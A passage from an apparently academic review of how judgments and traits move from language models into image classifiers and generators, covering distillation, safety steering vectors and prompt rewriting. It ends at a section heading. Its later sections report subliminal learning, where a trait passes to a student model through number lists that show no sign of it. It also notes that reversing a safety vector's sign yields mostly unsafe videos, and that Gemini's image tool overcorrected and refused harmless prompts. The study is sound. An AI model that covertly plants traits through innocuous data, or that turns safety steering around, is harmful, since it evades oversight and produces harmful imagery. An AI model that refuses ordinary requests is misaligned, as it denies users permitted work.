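The condition means that once the student's observation $o^S$ is known, nothing else in the teacher's observation $o^T$ affects the teacher's action $a^T$. If the teacher acts differently in two situations that look identical to the student, the student cannot imitate it without some error. To meet the condition, the method trains two encoders, one for each kind of observation, to map the same situation to nearly the same vector, and the teacher learns to act from that vector alone. Rewards train the teacher's policy but not the encoders, because training the encoders on rewards would let the teacher's private information leak back into the vectors. In simulated tasks, this substantially narrowed the gap between teacher and student, and the students outperformed those trained with strong alternative methods.

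For image labels, a simpler way to avoid distortion from the message is to show the teacher only the picture. But switching from text to pictures may itself change the teacher's verdicts, as it did with Llama-3.2-90B.

### What makes a good teacher

In *The Modality Focusing Hypothesis*, Xue, Gao and colleagues (2022) found that a more accurate teacher often doesn't produce a more accurate student. They trained a student to recognise spoken digits from noisy audio. Without a teacher, the student reached 68.36% accuracy. It reached 70.10% with an audio teacher that was 84.57% accurate, but only 69.73% with a teacher that used both audio and images and was 91.61% accurate.

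Their explanation starts from *decisive features*, the features of an input that determine the correct label. Some are *modality-general*, meaning that both modalities contain them, and the others are specific to one modality. In a video where the camera shows a guitarist but not the violinist beside him, the guitar is in both the sound and the picture, and the violin is only in the sound. An audio teacher's label "violin" can only confuse a student that works from the picture. If $d_0$ counts the shared decisive features and $d_a$ and $d_b$ those specific to each modality, the shared proportion is

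$$\gamma = \frac{d_0}{d_0+d_a+d_b}$$

The hypothesis is that students do better when the teacher relies on a larger proportion of shared features, even if this makes the teacher less accurate.

The cleanest test used artificial data, where the researchers knew which features the modalities shared. When half of the decisive features were shared, a teacher that used all the features was 89.62% accurate, but its student was 67.86% accurate, hardly better than a student trained without a teacher (67.64%). A teacher restricted to the shared features was only 73.41% accurate, but its student reached 70.25%.

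Nobody knows which features the two modalities share in real recordings, so Xue and colleagues estimated them. They trained two networks, one per modality, to agree with each other and with the correct labels. Then they scrambled one feature channel at a time and ranked the channels by how much the agreement fell. They used this ranking to choose which of a teacher's channels to switch off before training a student. The table gives the student's accuracy for emotions and its mean average precision for sound events, both in percent.

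| Task (teacher → student) | All channels on | Most shared channels off | Random channels off | Least shared channels off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions (audio → image) | 77.22 | 42.66 | 64.75 | 78.28 |
| Sound events (audio → video) | 38.78 | 28.65 | 35.95 | 39.81 |
| Sound events (video → audio) | 58.87 | 31.28 | 56.98 | 59.46 |

The results follow the predicted order, but the large differences are all drops in performance. A channel that matters for agreement between two accurate networks probably also matters for accuracy, so switching off the most shared channels may simply have made the teacher less accurate. Removing the least shared channels improved results by only about one point or less. The accompanying theorem covers only a linear two-class problem and bounds only the loss on the training data.

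Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Non-target Divergence Hypothesis*, object that the modality focusing hypothesis can't explain why distillation sometimes fails when the two modalities are well aligned, and that it gives no mathematical definition of shared features to measure. They look at the output probabilities instead. Let $k$ be the correct class, $b$ the two-way split between $k$ and everything else, and $\hat p$ and $\hat q$ the way that teacher and student divide the remaining probability among the wrong classes. Then

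$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathrm{KL}(b_p\,\|\,b_q) + (1-p_k)\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,\hat q)$$

Suppose an actor is happy. A teacher using the voice and a student using the face may both give "happy" a probability of 70%, but the teacher may put most of the remaining 30% on "surprised" while the student puts most of it on "calm". The hypothesis is that such disagreement over the incorrect emotions determines whether distillation works.

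To test it, Chen and colleagues ranked the teacher's channels by how much they contributed to this disagreement and switched off those that contributed most. On the same collection of acted emotions that Xue used, the student was 71.4% accurate without distillation and 70.8% with it. Its best result was 83.0%, with half of the teacher's channels off, compared with 77.7% when half were switched off at random. With a quarter of the channels off, the selected and random versions were almost the same, at 81.7% and 81.2%. Switching off the channels that contributed least to the disagreement made the student much less accurate (57.5% and 56.3%), so the choice of channels matters, but random selection also produced much of the improvement. These figures come from one of six distillation methods in the experiment, and the advantage over random selection was not consistent across the others.

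The non-target hypothesis explains little about a verdict of safe or unsafe. With only two classes, the single wrong class receives all the remaining probability, so the second term of the formula is zero. The failure with the cup of clear liquid therefore comes entirely from the first term. A content policy with several categories, such as violence, self-harm and weapons, would make the second term nonzero. Even then, the theory assumes that teacher and student have the same capacity and that both modalities are equally informative, and a large language model teaching a small image classifier is unlikely to satisfy either assumption.

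Xie and colleagues propose a criterion that engineers can check before training. It uses *mutual information* $I$, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. If $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the internal representations of teacher and student and $Y$ is the correct label, distillation should help when

$$I(H_1;H_2) > I(H_2;Y)$$

When the teacher and student share more information than the student already shares with the correct label, the teacher has something to add. Xie and colleagues tested this condition by blurring the teacher's images of handwritten digits until the student shared more with the label than with the teacher. Distillation raised the student's accuracy by up to 3.5 percentage points before this reversal and lowered it by as much as 46 points afterward. They proved that the condition is sufficient for distillation to help in a simplified linear model with Gaussian data.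 The review *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) points out that there is only empirical evidence that distillation fails when the condition isn't met. The condition also counts shared information that is irrelevant to the label.

Of these experiments, Xie's on sentiment is the closest to a language model teaching a judgment. The teacher classified transcripts of people speaking on video as positive or negative with 71.9% accuracy. Distillation raised the accuracy of a student given only the pictures from 62.3% to 63.4%, and that of a student given only the sound from 59.4% to 61.7%. This closed about a ninth of the gap to the teacher for pictures and less than a fifth for sound.

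All of these experiments test recognition (of digits, emotions, sounds, objects or moods), and none tests moral judgment. Moral verdicts are probably harder to distil, because they may depend more on facts outside the picture. A photograph of someone cycling away, for example, usually doesn't show whether they own the bicycle. If moral verdicts do depend more on such facts, the shared proportion $\gamma$ is smaller and the student has to average over more possibilities.

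### Captions, class names and content policies

Most of what image classifiers learn from language models concerns what is in a picture. *TextTeacher* (Nauen, Frolov and colleagues, 2026), for example, transfers this knowledge through captions. The researchers started with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by object. An existing captioning model described each photograph, a language model shortened the description to keywords, and a frozen text encoder turned the keywords into a vector. The image classifier was trained to predict the correct object and to produce a vector close to the one for its image's caption and far from the vectors for other captions. After training, the researchers removed the text part, leaving an ordinary image classifier.

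Across 15 classifiers, accuracy typically rose by 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points, with a maximum of 2.7. When some of the object labels were wrong, the improvement reached 8.4 points, presumably because the captions provided a second source of information about the picture. Captions that describe nurses or criminals in stereotyped terms would presumably influence the classifier too, but these results again measure only object recognition, so they wouldn't show that influence.

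Class descriptions are cheaper, because the engineers need one short text per class and not one per image. The usual teacher is a model like CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures to give an image and its caption similar vectors. For a phrase such as "a photo of a ladder", the model compares the vector $t_k$ of the phrase with the vector $f(v)$ of the image:

$$p_k(v) \propto \exp\big(\cos(f(v),\,t_k)/\zeta\big)$$

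where $\zeta$ is again a temperature. These probabilities are soft labels that need no human annotator. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *PCoreSet*, used them to train small classifiers for which people had labelled only a few images, and performance improved on all 11 datasets. The engineers could write "a photo of a dangerous situation" just as easily, but the verdict would then depend on how people who write captions use the word "dangerous".

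Training on labels based on content policies comes closest to transferring a moral judgment. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes a classifier that checks images for harmful content. Gemini 2 Flash labelled images using written policies and a few examples, and the developers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on those labels. This student is itself a vision-language model, built on Gemma 3, so it starts with much of the relevant knowledge and has less to learn from the labels than a plain image classifier would. People wrote the policies, so a student that follows them hasn't necessarily acquired any of Gemini's values. Testing whether it has would require cases that the policies leave open.

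A model that judges images against a vague policy produces poor labels. *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling* (2025) describes a way to get better verdicts from a multimodal language model. The procedure first rewrites each rule in objective terms and checks whether the rule is relevant to the image. It then breaks the rule into preconditions. For example, a rule against showing people in mortal danger might require that a person is visible and that the danger is real. The model judges each precondition either quickly, from the probabilities of its possible answers, corrected for bias, or by writing out longer reasoning. A procedure like this could also help with distillation, because a student can also check the image for preconditions that refer to visible things.

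Automatic image safety checkers can differ widely in how often they agree with people. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people labelled 400 generated images as safe or unsafe, with fairly strong agreement (a kappa of 0.786, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Three automatic checkers matched the people's final labels on 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2% of the images. Using the weakest checker as a teacher would give the student many wrong labels.

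### Agreement with the teacher, and with its mistakes

A test of whether a student has acquired its teacher's judgments has to measure how often the two agree, because high accuracy on human labels is not evidence of transfer. In Xie's sentiment experiment, the text teacher was right 71.9% of the time and the picture student 63.4%. With those accuracies, they could agree on anywhere from 35% of videos, if they never made mistakes on the same ones, to about 92%, if their mistakes overlapped as much as possible. Xie, Xue and Chen all report accuracy, which can't distinguish between these possibilities.

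Kang and colleagues came closer to measuring this. They noticed that the teacher's probabilities fall into clusters and favour some classes over others, partly because of its original training data and the wording of the class descriptions. At a temperature of 1, the loss gives the student the target

$$q^*(v) = (1-\lambda)\,y + \lambda\,p(v)$$

so a cluster of teacher outputs with centre $\mu$ should reappear in the student around $(1-\lambda)y+\lambda\mu$. This follows almost automatically if the student fits its target well, so the interesting question is whether real students do. They trained one student with the teacher's soft labels and another without them, using a single human-labelled image per class. The outputs of the distilled student were consistently nearer to the predicted centres.

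This is good evidence that students inherit a teacher's biases in recognising objects. It is weaker evidence about new cases, because the researchers measured the distances on the same unlabelled images for which the student had received the teacher's soft labels. Kang and colleagues regard the inherited pattern as mostly useful, since a student with few labels can learn from it which classes resemble each other. A teacher's pattern of moral verdicts might be useful in the same way, or the student might inherit a prejudice from it.

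The averaging result predicts that a student will inherit its teacher's mistakes when they follow something visible in the picture, but not when they are random. Suppose that a teacher wrongly flags one in ten harmless pictures, completely at random. The student's best answer for every harmless picture is then 0.1, so it flags none of them and is more accurate than its teacher. But if the teacher wrongly flags every picture of a kitchen knife, averaging doesn't remove the mistake, and the student learns to flag kitchen knives. Social biases can often be inherited in the same way, because they follow visible traits such as skin colour or clothing.

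Human labels correct such a mistake only if they have enough weight. If people label the knife picture safe and the teacher gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.9, the student's target for "unsafe" is $0.9\lambda$. This exceeds 0.5 when $\lambda$ is above about 0.56, and the student then learns the teacher's label instead of the human one. For pictures without human labels, the student learns only from the teacher's labels.

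Engineers can at least look for these mistakes before training the student, because the mistakes are in the labels, unlike the cat preference that Amjith and colleagues transferred through number sequences. They could compare the teacher's labels for pairs of pictures that differ only in a person's skin colour or in whether a knife is present.

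## Language models that read or rewrite an image generator's prompt

Unlike a teacher model, which must judge each picture it labels, a language model used as an image generator's text encoder is not asked to make judgments.

### Hidden states instead of answers

A language model represents each piece of its input as a vector, called a *hidden state*, which every layer updates. In a conversation, the model uses its hidden states to choose the first word of its reply, adds that word to the text and repeats the process. A language model used as a text encoder stops before choosing the first word. In Qwen-Image-Edit, a generator that alters existing pictures, the picture and the instruction pass once through the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-VL, and the last layer's hidden states go to the diffusion model, according to *Analysis-by-Proxy* (2026). The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) says the original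 Qwen-Image treats written prompts in the same way.

In symbols, the language model $f$ turns the user's prompt $u$ and the developer's standing instruction $s$ (the *system prompt*) into vectors $e$, and the generator $g$ turns these and some random noise $\epsilon$ into a picture $x$:

$$e = f(u; s), \qquad x = g(e, \epsilon)$$

Neither formula includes a reply from the model. The model might refuse a chat request to describe a murder in gory detail, but a text encoder writes no words, so it can't write a refusal. Some designs do let the model write. In *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026), a vision-language model first reasons in words about a page of visual instructions, and the hidden states of those words also go to the generator. A refusal could then reach the generator as vectors, though it's hard to guess what the generator would draw from them.

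A hidden state that marked a prompt as harmful would not stop the generator from drawing it. The generator learned from captioned pictures to draw what a caption describes, and those pictures did not train it to draw something milder when the caption is disturbing.

### What the hidden states carry

Information about harm reaches the generator. *InGuard* (2026) describes a small classifier that rates prompts for pornography, gore and copyright risk from the text encoder's vectors alone, in generators such as Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) reports that linear classifiers can detect strong safety signals inside generators early in the drawing process. But a generator needs to represent gore to draw it, so these results are evidence of knowledge, not disapproval. Engineers can turn such knowledge into refusals in a model that answers in text. *Harnessing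 Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) found that adding a refusal direction learned from text made vision-language models decline more unsafe images, along with some safe ones, but an image generator has no refusals to strengthen in this way.

The hidden states also carry social associations. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) gave eight generators prompts such as "A botanist". On a scale from 0 (even) to 1, they scored how unevenly the pictures were spread over categories of gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. The four generators with language models as encoders scored higher than the four with older encoders. The two groups also differ in their training pictures, so a test within one generator is more informative. On prompts that named only an occupation, removing Qwen-Image's default system prompt lowered its score from 0.859 to 0.845.

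The team also had the language model decode its vectors for neutral prompts back into text. The text often mentioned gender, and its demographic details matched those of the generated pictures 64% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if 70% of both the texts and the pictures depicted men and the rest women, the two would agree 58% of the time by chance.

The team tried to reduce the bias by replacing the system prompt with a fixed instruction to be fair, but this raised Qwen-Image's bias score to 0.880 and that of another generator, SANA1.5, from 0.857 to 0.872. A different method, which had the language model look for likely stereotypes in each prompt and write an instruction suited to that prompt, lowered the scores to 0.804 and 0.746. A likely reason is that a language model applies a general principle such as fairness mostly by working out what it implies in a particular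 case, and a text encoder can't do this unless engineers let it write something first.

Changing the encoder can make pictures safer. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same generator with three encoders on almost 8 million images, after a classifier had filtered out the unsafe ones. They tested it with 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them meant to elicit unsafe pictures. The share of unsafe pictures was 16.6% with T5-Gemma, 14.7% with CLIP and 9.6% with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to unlearn unsafe content. CLIP and SafeCLIP have the same architecture, so the difference between them probably comes from the safety training.

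In *SafeText*, Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025) fine-tuned the encoder but not the image generator. The training greatly changed the encoder's vectors for unsafe prompts and barely changed those for safe ones, and the generator then produced harmless images for unsafe prompts. The encoder no longer represents unsafe prompts accurately, but the generator would still draw a stabbing if it received the vectors for one.

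### Moving a safety direction between models

Engineers can add a vector to an encoder's output instead of retraining the encoder. In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) computed such a vector in one language model and used it in image generators that rely on other encoders. The source models were Llama3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. Two of the target generators, Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, use Qwen language models as encoders. In the other two, Flux1-Schnell and Flux1-Dev, the team changed only the output of the T5-XXL encoder.

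The method starts from 1,000 pairs of prompts that describe nearly the same scene, one safely and one not. In one pair, a man lies still on a city sidewalk at night, and in the other a bloodied corpse lies there. Let $\bar h_s(x)$ be the source model's last-layer hidden states for prompt $x$, averaged over its words. The safety direction is the average difference between the safe prompts $x_i^+$ and the unsafe prompts $x_i^-$:

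$$v_s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\bar h_s(x_i^+) - \bar h_s(x_i^-)\big]$$

This vector means nothing in another model, whose hidden states have different coordinates and often a different number of them. The team therefore ran 27,000 harmless texts through both models and fitted a map from one set of vectors to the other. With the centred source vectors as the columns of $\tilde H_s$ and the target vectors as the columns of $\tilde H_t$, the *ridge* version of the map is the matrix

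$$W = \arg\min_{W}\ \lVert W\tilde H_s - \tilde H_t\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

where the penalty $\lambda$ discourages extreme entries. A stricter version allows, roughly, only rotations and reflections, and a third uses a small neural network. No unsafe text from the target is involved in any of them.

The map may stretch or shrink the direction, so the team reset its length. If $\beta$ is the typical length of the target's centred vectors divided by that of the source's, then

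$$v_t = \beta\,\lVert v_s\rVert\,\frac{W v_s}{\lVert W v_s\rVert}, \qquad \hat h_t(x) = h_t(x) + \alpha\, v_t$$

The generator draws from $\hat h_t$ instead of $h_t$, and the engineer chooses the strength $\alpha$. Without the rescaling, the steering was weaker and less stable.

The table gives three figures for each generator: the percentage of 4,703 risky prompts that led to a picture flagged by either of two detectors, how well pictures match their harmless captions (higher is better), and FID, which measures how far the pictures are from real ones (lower is better). The strength was 3 for Z-Image-Turbo and 5 for the others, and the transferred directions came from Llama.

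| Vector added | Flux1-Schnell | Flux1-Dev | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 / 0.319 / 29.2 | 28.6 / 0.309 / 34.5 | 38.4 / 0.332 / 31.5 | 30.4 / 0.319 / 31.7 |
| Random | 28.1 / 0.313 / 31.8 | 29.9 / 0.306 / 36.6 | 22.2 / 0.279 / 42.1 | 17.1 / 0.274 / 45.8 |
| Learned in the target | 8.5 / 0.306 / 35.3 | 9.6 / 0.296 / 43.5 | 16.3 / 0.318 / 34.6 | 9.1 / 0.288 / 42.1 |
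| Transferred, ridge | 11.0 / 0.306 / 35.5 | 12.4 / 0.297 / 42.4 | 17.1 / 0.319 / 33.9 | 10.5 / 0.287 / 42.2 |
| Transferred, rotation | 3.8 / 0.308 / 34.4 | 3.5 / 0.284 / 49.1 | 8.7 / 0.297 / 43.1 | 0.2 / 0.249 / 73.5 |

With the ridge map, a direction from Llama worked almost as well as one learned from unsafe prompts in the target, and it reduced image quality by about the same amount. The rotation reduced unsafe output further, to 0.2% on Z-Image-Turbo, but it damaged that model's pictures so badly that the low rate means little.

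On the two Flux generators, a random vector hardly changed unsafe output, so the effect there depends on the direction. On Qwen-Image, a random vector achieved about three quarters of the ridge direction's reduction, and on Z-Image-Turbo about two thirds, so some of the apparent safety in those generators may come simply from disturbing the prompt. The ridge direction still did better than the random one on all three measures, so disturbance can't be the whole explanation.

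The quality figures may also be too favorable. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) found that safety methods with competitive scores on FID and caption match still make generators worse at drawing the right objects in the right numbers and relationships.

### A value, or a direction that an engineer applies?

Poppi and colleagues conclude that models share safety representations. But the representation they transferred seems closer to a concept than to a value, because the source model never judged any of the prompts. The dataset already labeled which prompt in each pair was safe, and the model supplied only the difference between its representations of the two.

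The same method also works for concepts unrelated to danger, such as Adidas shoes, which Llama presumably has no objection to. The team took ordinary captions, replaced "a person" with "Taylor Swift" or "shoes" with "Adidas shoes", and computed directions that removed the singer or the brand from the example pictures they show.

The engineer also chooses the sign of $\alpha$, so the same vector can be used to produce gore as easily as to avoid it. In a test on the video generator Wan2.2, about 7% of videos were unsafe at a strength of 5 and about 75% at a strength of −3.

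The generator's behaviour changed on new prompts, and a signal from the language model caused the change, as the definition of transfer used here requires. But the verdicts it moved towards came from the dataset, not the language model. A better test of whether a value transferred would compute the direction in two copies of a source model, one with safety training and one without. If both directions worked equally well, the safety training would have contributed nothing. Poppi and colleagues instead compared source models of different families and sizes, and the larger Llama and Mistral models gave milder steering that preserved the pictures better.

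The basic method also adds the same vector to every prompt, whether or not the prompt is risky. *Keep It CALM* (2026) examined a related operation, removing a single "unsafe" direction from three text encoders. Removal changed unsafe prompts most, but it also changed harmless ones. It may not make the pictures safer, either. In *No Safe Dose*, the share of unsafe pictures went from 15.6% to 16.8% when the unsafe direction was removed from the encoder's output. These results may differ from Poppi's because removing a direction only makes prompts neutral along it, whereas Poppi's method pushes them towards the safe side.

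### Do models converge on the same representations?

Steering across models fits the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They suggested that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared representation of the world, whatever modality they learned from. If that were true in detail, a value represented in one model might already have a counterpart in every other model.

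Milano and Nolfi (2026), in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, extended the idea to action. They trained a simulated agent to follow 108 instructions, such as "pick up the blue key", by imitating a program that could already follow them. They then compared the vectors that the agent and several other models assigned to those instructions, using *precision@k*, the share of an instruction's $k$ nearest neighbours in one model that are also among its $k$ nearest in another. At $k=15$, the agent's overlap with three language models and one vision-language model was 0.70 to 0.73 according to the abstract, or 0.66 to 0.70 according to the paper's table. The overlap expected by chance is about 0.13.

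A very crude similarity could produce such a score. The instructions combine six action phrases, three objects and six colours, so each instruction has 17 others of the same colour. If two models both grouped instructions by colour but otherwise ordered them at random, the expected overlap between their $k$ nearest neighbours would be $k/17$, which is 0.88 for 15 neighbours and 0.06 for one. The measured overlap for one neighbour was 0.04 to 0.07. The agent's vectors also come from the part of its network that reads the instruction, so they represent the words in a way that is useful for acting, not the movements themselves. Milano and Nolfi acknowledge that their instructions and environment are very simple, and that geometric similarity doesn't establish that two models use their representations in the same way.

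Similar doubts apply to larger comparisons of text and images. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an item's ten nearest neighbours overlap between an image model and a language model. The overlap was 0.135 among 1,024 captioned pictures and 0.008 among 15 million. In a small collection, a car's nearest match in both models may be the only other car. In a large one, the nearest match in the image model is a car in the same pose, while in the language model it is a caption about the same make. The two models share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently.

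Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks get higher similarity scores for purely statistical reasons. After they corrected for this, the evidence for global convergence largely disappeared, but agreement about near neighbours remained. Koepke and colleagues reply that near neighbours in a collection of about a thousand items still reflect only broad categories. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that agreement drops in larger collections at least partly because of scale, since ten neighbours out of millions is a much stricter test than ten out of a thousand.

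The steering results don't depend on how this dispute ends, because a text encoder and a language model both read text, so mapping one to the other requires no convergence between text and images. The difference between a corpse and a sleeping man is also broad. A rule that separates a surgical photograph from a gory one would need finer agreement, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

Even a perfectly shared representation would not contain the value. Two people can agree that stealing sweets resembles stealing a bicycle but disagree about whether either is wrong. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) trained agents to choose among actions that people had rated for morality. Agents whose similarity judgments were closer to people's learned faster and took fewer bad actions while learning. But they still had to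 learn from the ratings which actions were bad, and the paper calls such representations "helpful (although not sufficient)".

### Rewriting the request

A language model can have a more direct influence if it rewrites the prompt, because the generator then receives the model's own wording. *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) describes the practice as widespread. Its usual purpose is to improve the picture. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model expands a short request into a structured description with fields for objects, positions and lighting. The model has to infer whatever the user left out. Given "a nurse at work", it might have to choose the nurse's age and sex, and its assumptions about nurses would then end up in the picture.

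Other systems rewrite prompts for safety. *SPOT* (2026) leaves safe prompts unchanged and has a language model propose safer versions of risky ones that stay close to the original. It then checks the finished picture with a vision-language model. *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (2025) reports that unsafe pictures occasionally appear even after rewriting. When one does, its system adds a phrase to the prompt asking for a safe and respectful composition and generates a new picture.

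A well-meant rule can still produce bad results if it is applied without regard to context. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reports that Google paused the generation of images of people in its Gemini app in February 2024, after the app produced misleading images of the race of historical figures. *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) explains that Google had tuned the feature, built on its model Imagen 2, to show a range of people in response to requests such as one for football players. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Separately, the model had become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts.

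Raghavan doesn't say what the tuning consisted of. Google may have rewritten prompts, trained the model differently or done both, so the case is not evidence about prompt rewriting in particular. It shows that a value developers intended can affect the images and still make them worse if the system applies it without checking whether it fits the request.

*Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) tests for this kind of failure with 60 prompts, some of which leave gender and race open ("farmer") and some of which don't ("pope", "samurai"). *Precision* is the share of depicted demographic groups that fit the prompt, and *recall* is the share of fitting groups that are depicted. For gender, a generator that draws both male and female popes has a precision of one half, and one that draws only male farmers has a recall of one half. Most generators had high precision but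 low recall.

Adding "male" or "female" to prompts at random made Stable Diffusion 3.5's images more diverse but less precise. The best results came from asking the language model Llama 3 which groups fit each prompt and adding its answer to the prompt. Llama supplied the knowledge of which groups fit prompts about popes or farmers, but the researchers chose the goal of showing every group that fits.

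Vaguer rewrites reduce bias less. When Park and colleagues had language models rewrite prompts to reduce stereotypes, "A doctor" became "A healthcare professional in diverse settings", which specifies diverse settings rather than diverse people. The bias score fell only from 0.859 to 0.850 on Qwen-Image and rose slightly on SANA1.5.

Rewriting prompts does not train the image generator, however good the rewrites are. Anyone who runs an open-weight generator can leave out the rewriter, and the unchanged generator will then generate images from the original prompt.

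## Traits carried by unrelated training data

Traits can move between models through training data that shows no visible sign of them. By contrast, when a language model rewrites a prompt, anyone can read the new wording and object to it.

### A preference hidden in numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can acquire a preference for owls from training on lists of numbers, which they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* describes the usual procedure. Researchers give a teacher model a system prompt saying that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. They ask it to continue lists of random numbers and discard every reply that contains anything other than numbers. Then they fine-tune a student model, a fresh copy of the same base model, on the remaining lists. The student never receives the prompt about cats, but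 after fine-tuning it may name the cat when asked for its favourite animal.

In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B originally named the cat in 3.1% of its answers. That rose to 91.1% after it was trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred cats. Another student, trained on numbers from a teacher without that preference, named the cat in 2.9% of its answers, so training on numbers was not enough by itself to cause the increase.

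### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why this can happen, which Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate in a simple form. Suppose that teacher and student start with the same weights, and that acquiring the trait moved the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the outputs used for training respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes one small gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce that difference, its weights move by

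$$\delta = \eta\,J^\top J\,\Delta, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \Delta\cdot\delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. It moves partly in the teacher's direction unless the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs. If the teacher acquired its trait through a small gradient step, the student's step also brings the student closer to the trait. The argument doesn't depend on what the outputs mean, which is why numbers can carry the trait.

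The theorem holds only under strict conditions. If the two networks have different starting points, the gap between their weights mostly reflects their separate histories, and moving in that direction isn't useful. The theorem also covers only the first step. Zhang and Chen point out that later steps start from different weights and are not guaranteed to go in the right direction.

The same effect appears over many training steps in an experiment with handwritten digits, which involves no language. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated it with a small network that has one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. They trained the teacher to recognise digits using only the digit outputs, but the extra outputs also changed because they depend on the same inner layers. The student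 started with the same random weights as the teacher and learned only to match the three extra outputs on images of random noise. It saw no digits or labels during training, yet it recognised 55.28% of digits on average over 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing.

In about 78% of the training steps, the change that helped the student match the extra outputs also pointed slightly towards better digit recognition. The overlap was tiny, with an average cosine of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10.14%, though the student still matched the extra outputs equally well. In a similar experiment, Li's team measured 75.16% accuracy with shared starting weights and 9.52% with different ones.

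In practice, transfer also depends on whether the change to the teacher affects the outputs used to train the student. Zhang and Chen taught a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothes, then trained students only on its ordinary outputs for handwritten digits. In a narrow, fully connected network, the student picked up about 41% of the teacher's confusion. Convolutional networks, a standard design for image recognition, passed on almost none of it.

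### From number sequences to pictures

Amjith and colleagues, who ran the cat experiment described in the opening section, tested whether a trait learned from numbers also affects pictures. They chose Qwen3-VL-8B because its language model processes both text and images and also serves as the text encoder of Qwen-Image 2.1. They picked 35 traits, including animals, colours, patterns and art styles, and told a separate teacher to love each one. Each teacher generated 100,000 sequences of two-digit numbers for its students. Training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to each weight matrix. The training data contained no images, and only the language model was changed.

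The first test used pictures unrelated to the trait, such as clouds and street scenes. Let $\bar h_S$ be the student's average hidden state on these pictures and $\bar h_{\text{ref}}$ the original model's. For a trait $t$ such as cats, let $d_t$ be the difference between the original model's average hidden state on photos of cats and on photos of other animals. The *image shift* is the student's movement in that direction, as a fraction of the distance:

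$$\Delta_t = \frac{\langle \bar h_S - \bar h_{\text{ref}},\ d_t/\lVert d_t\rVert\rangle}{\lVert d_t\rVert}$$

A value of 0 means the unrelated pictures did not move towards cats, and 100% means they moved as far towards cats as photos of cats are from photos of other animals. Of 56 students, 53 shifted towards their trait. The average shift was 5.44% for the main animals and colours, 8.96% for art styles and 23.77% for patterns. Students of a teacher without a trait hardly moved (−0.08% for the same animals and colours), so training on numbers alone did not cause the shift. All 18 students built on a different model, Molmo2, also shifted towards their traits.

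These shifts were large enough to affect how the students classified pictures. In one test, a photo of one animal gradually faded into a photo of another. In this and similar tests, 26 of 30 students recognised their own trait earlier than students trained on other traits did. Picture labels produced by such a student would probably be slightly biased.

Amjith and colleagues then installed the students as Qwen-Image's text encoder, leaving the rest of the generator unchanged. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the trait appeared than with the original encoder.

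| Student | Prompt | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | "My favorite cute creature." | +8.9 | 3.7 to 14.6 |
| Cat | "My favorite animal." | +5.7 | 0.0 to 11.5 |
| Owl | "A creature of the night." | +7.9 | 2.1 to 15.2 |
| Leopard | "A spotted animal." | +9.4 | 2.6 to 16.7 |
| Lion | "My favorite animal." | +4.7 | 1.0 to 9.4 |
| Tiger | "A predator." | +4.2 | 0.5 to 8.3 |
| Colours | nine prompts, such as "A rose." | +0.6 | 0.1 to 1.6 |
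| Art styles | 16 scenes | +0.8 | 0.0 to 2.0 |
| Patterns | 16 scenes | −1.6 | −3.1 to −0.4 |

The animals became modestly more common in the pictures, but colours, styles and patterns barely changed or became rarer. The effect was specific to each animal, since the cat students didn't produce more lions or vice versa. Patterns shifted the image representations by far the most but didn't become more common in the pictures, so a change in a model's representations is poor evidence that its output will change.

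### Loved cats and hated cats

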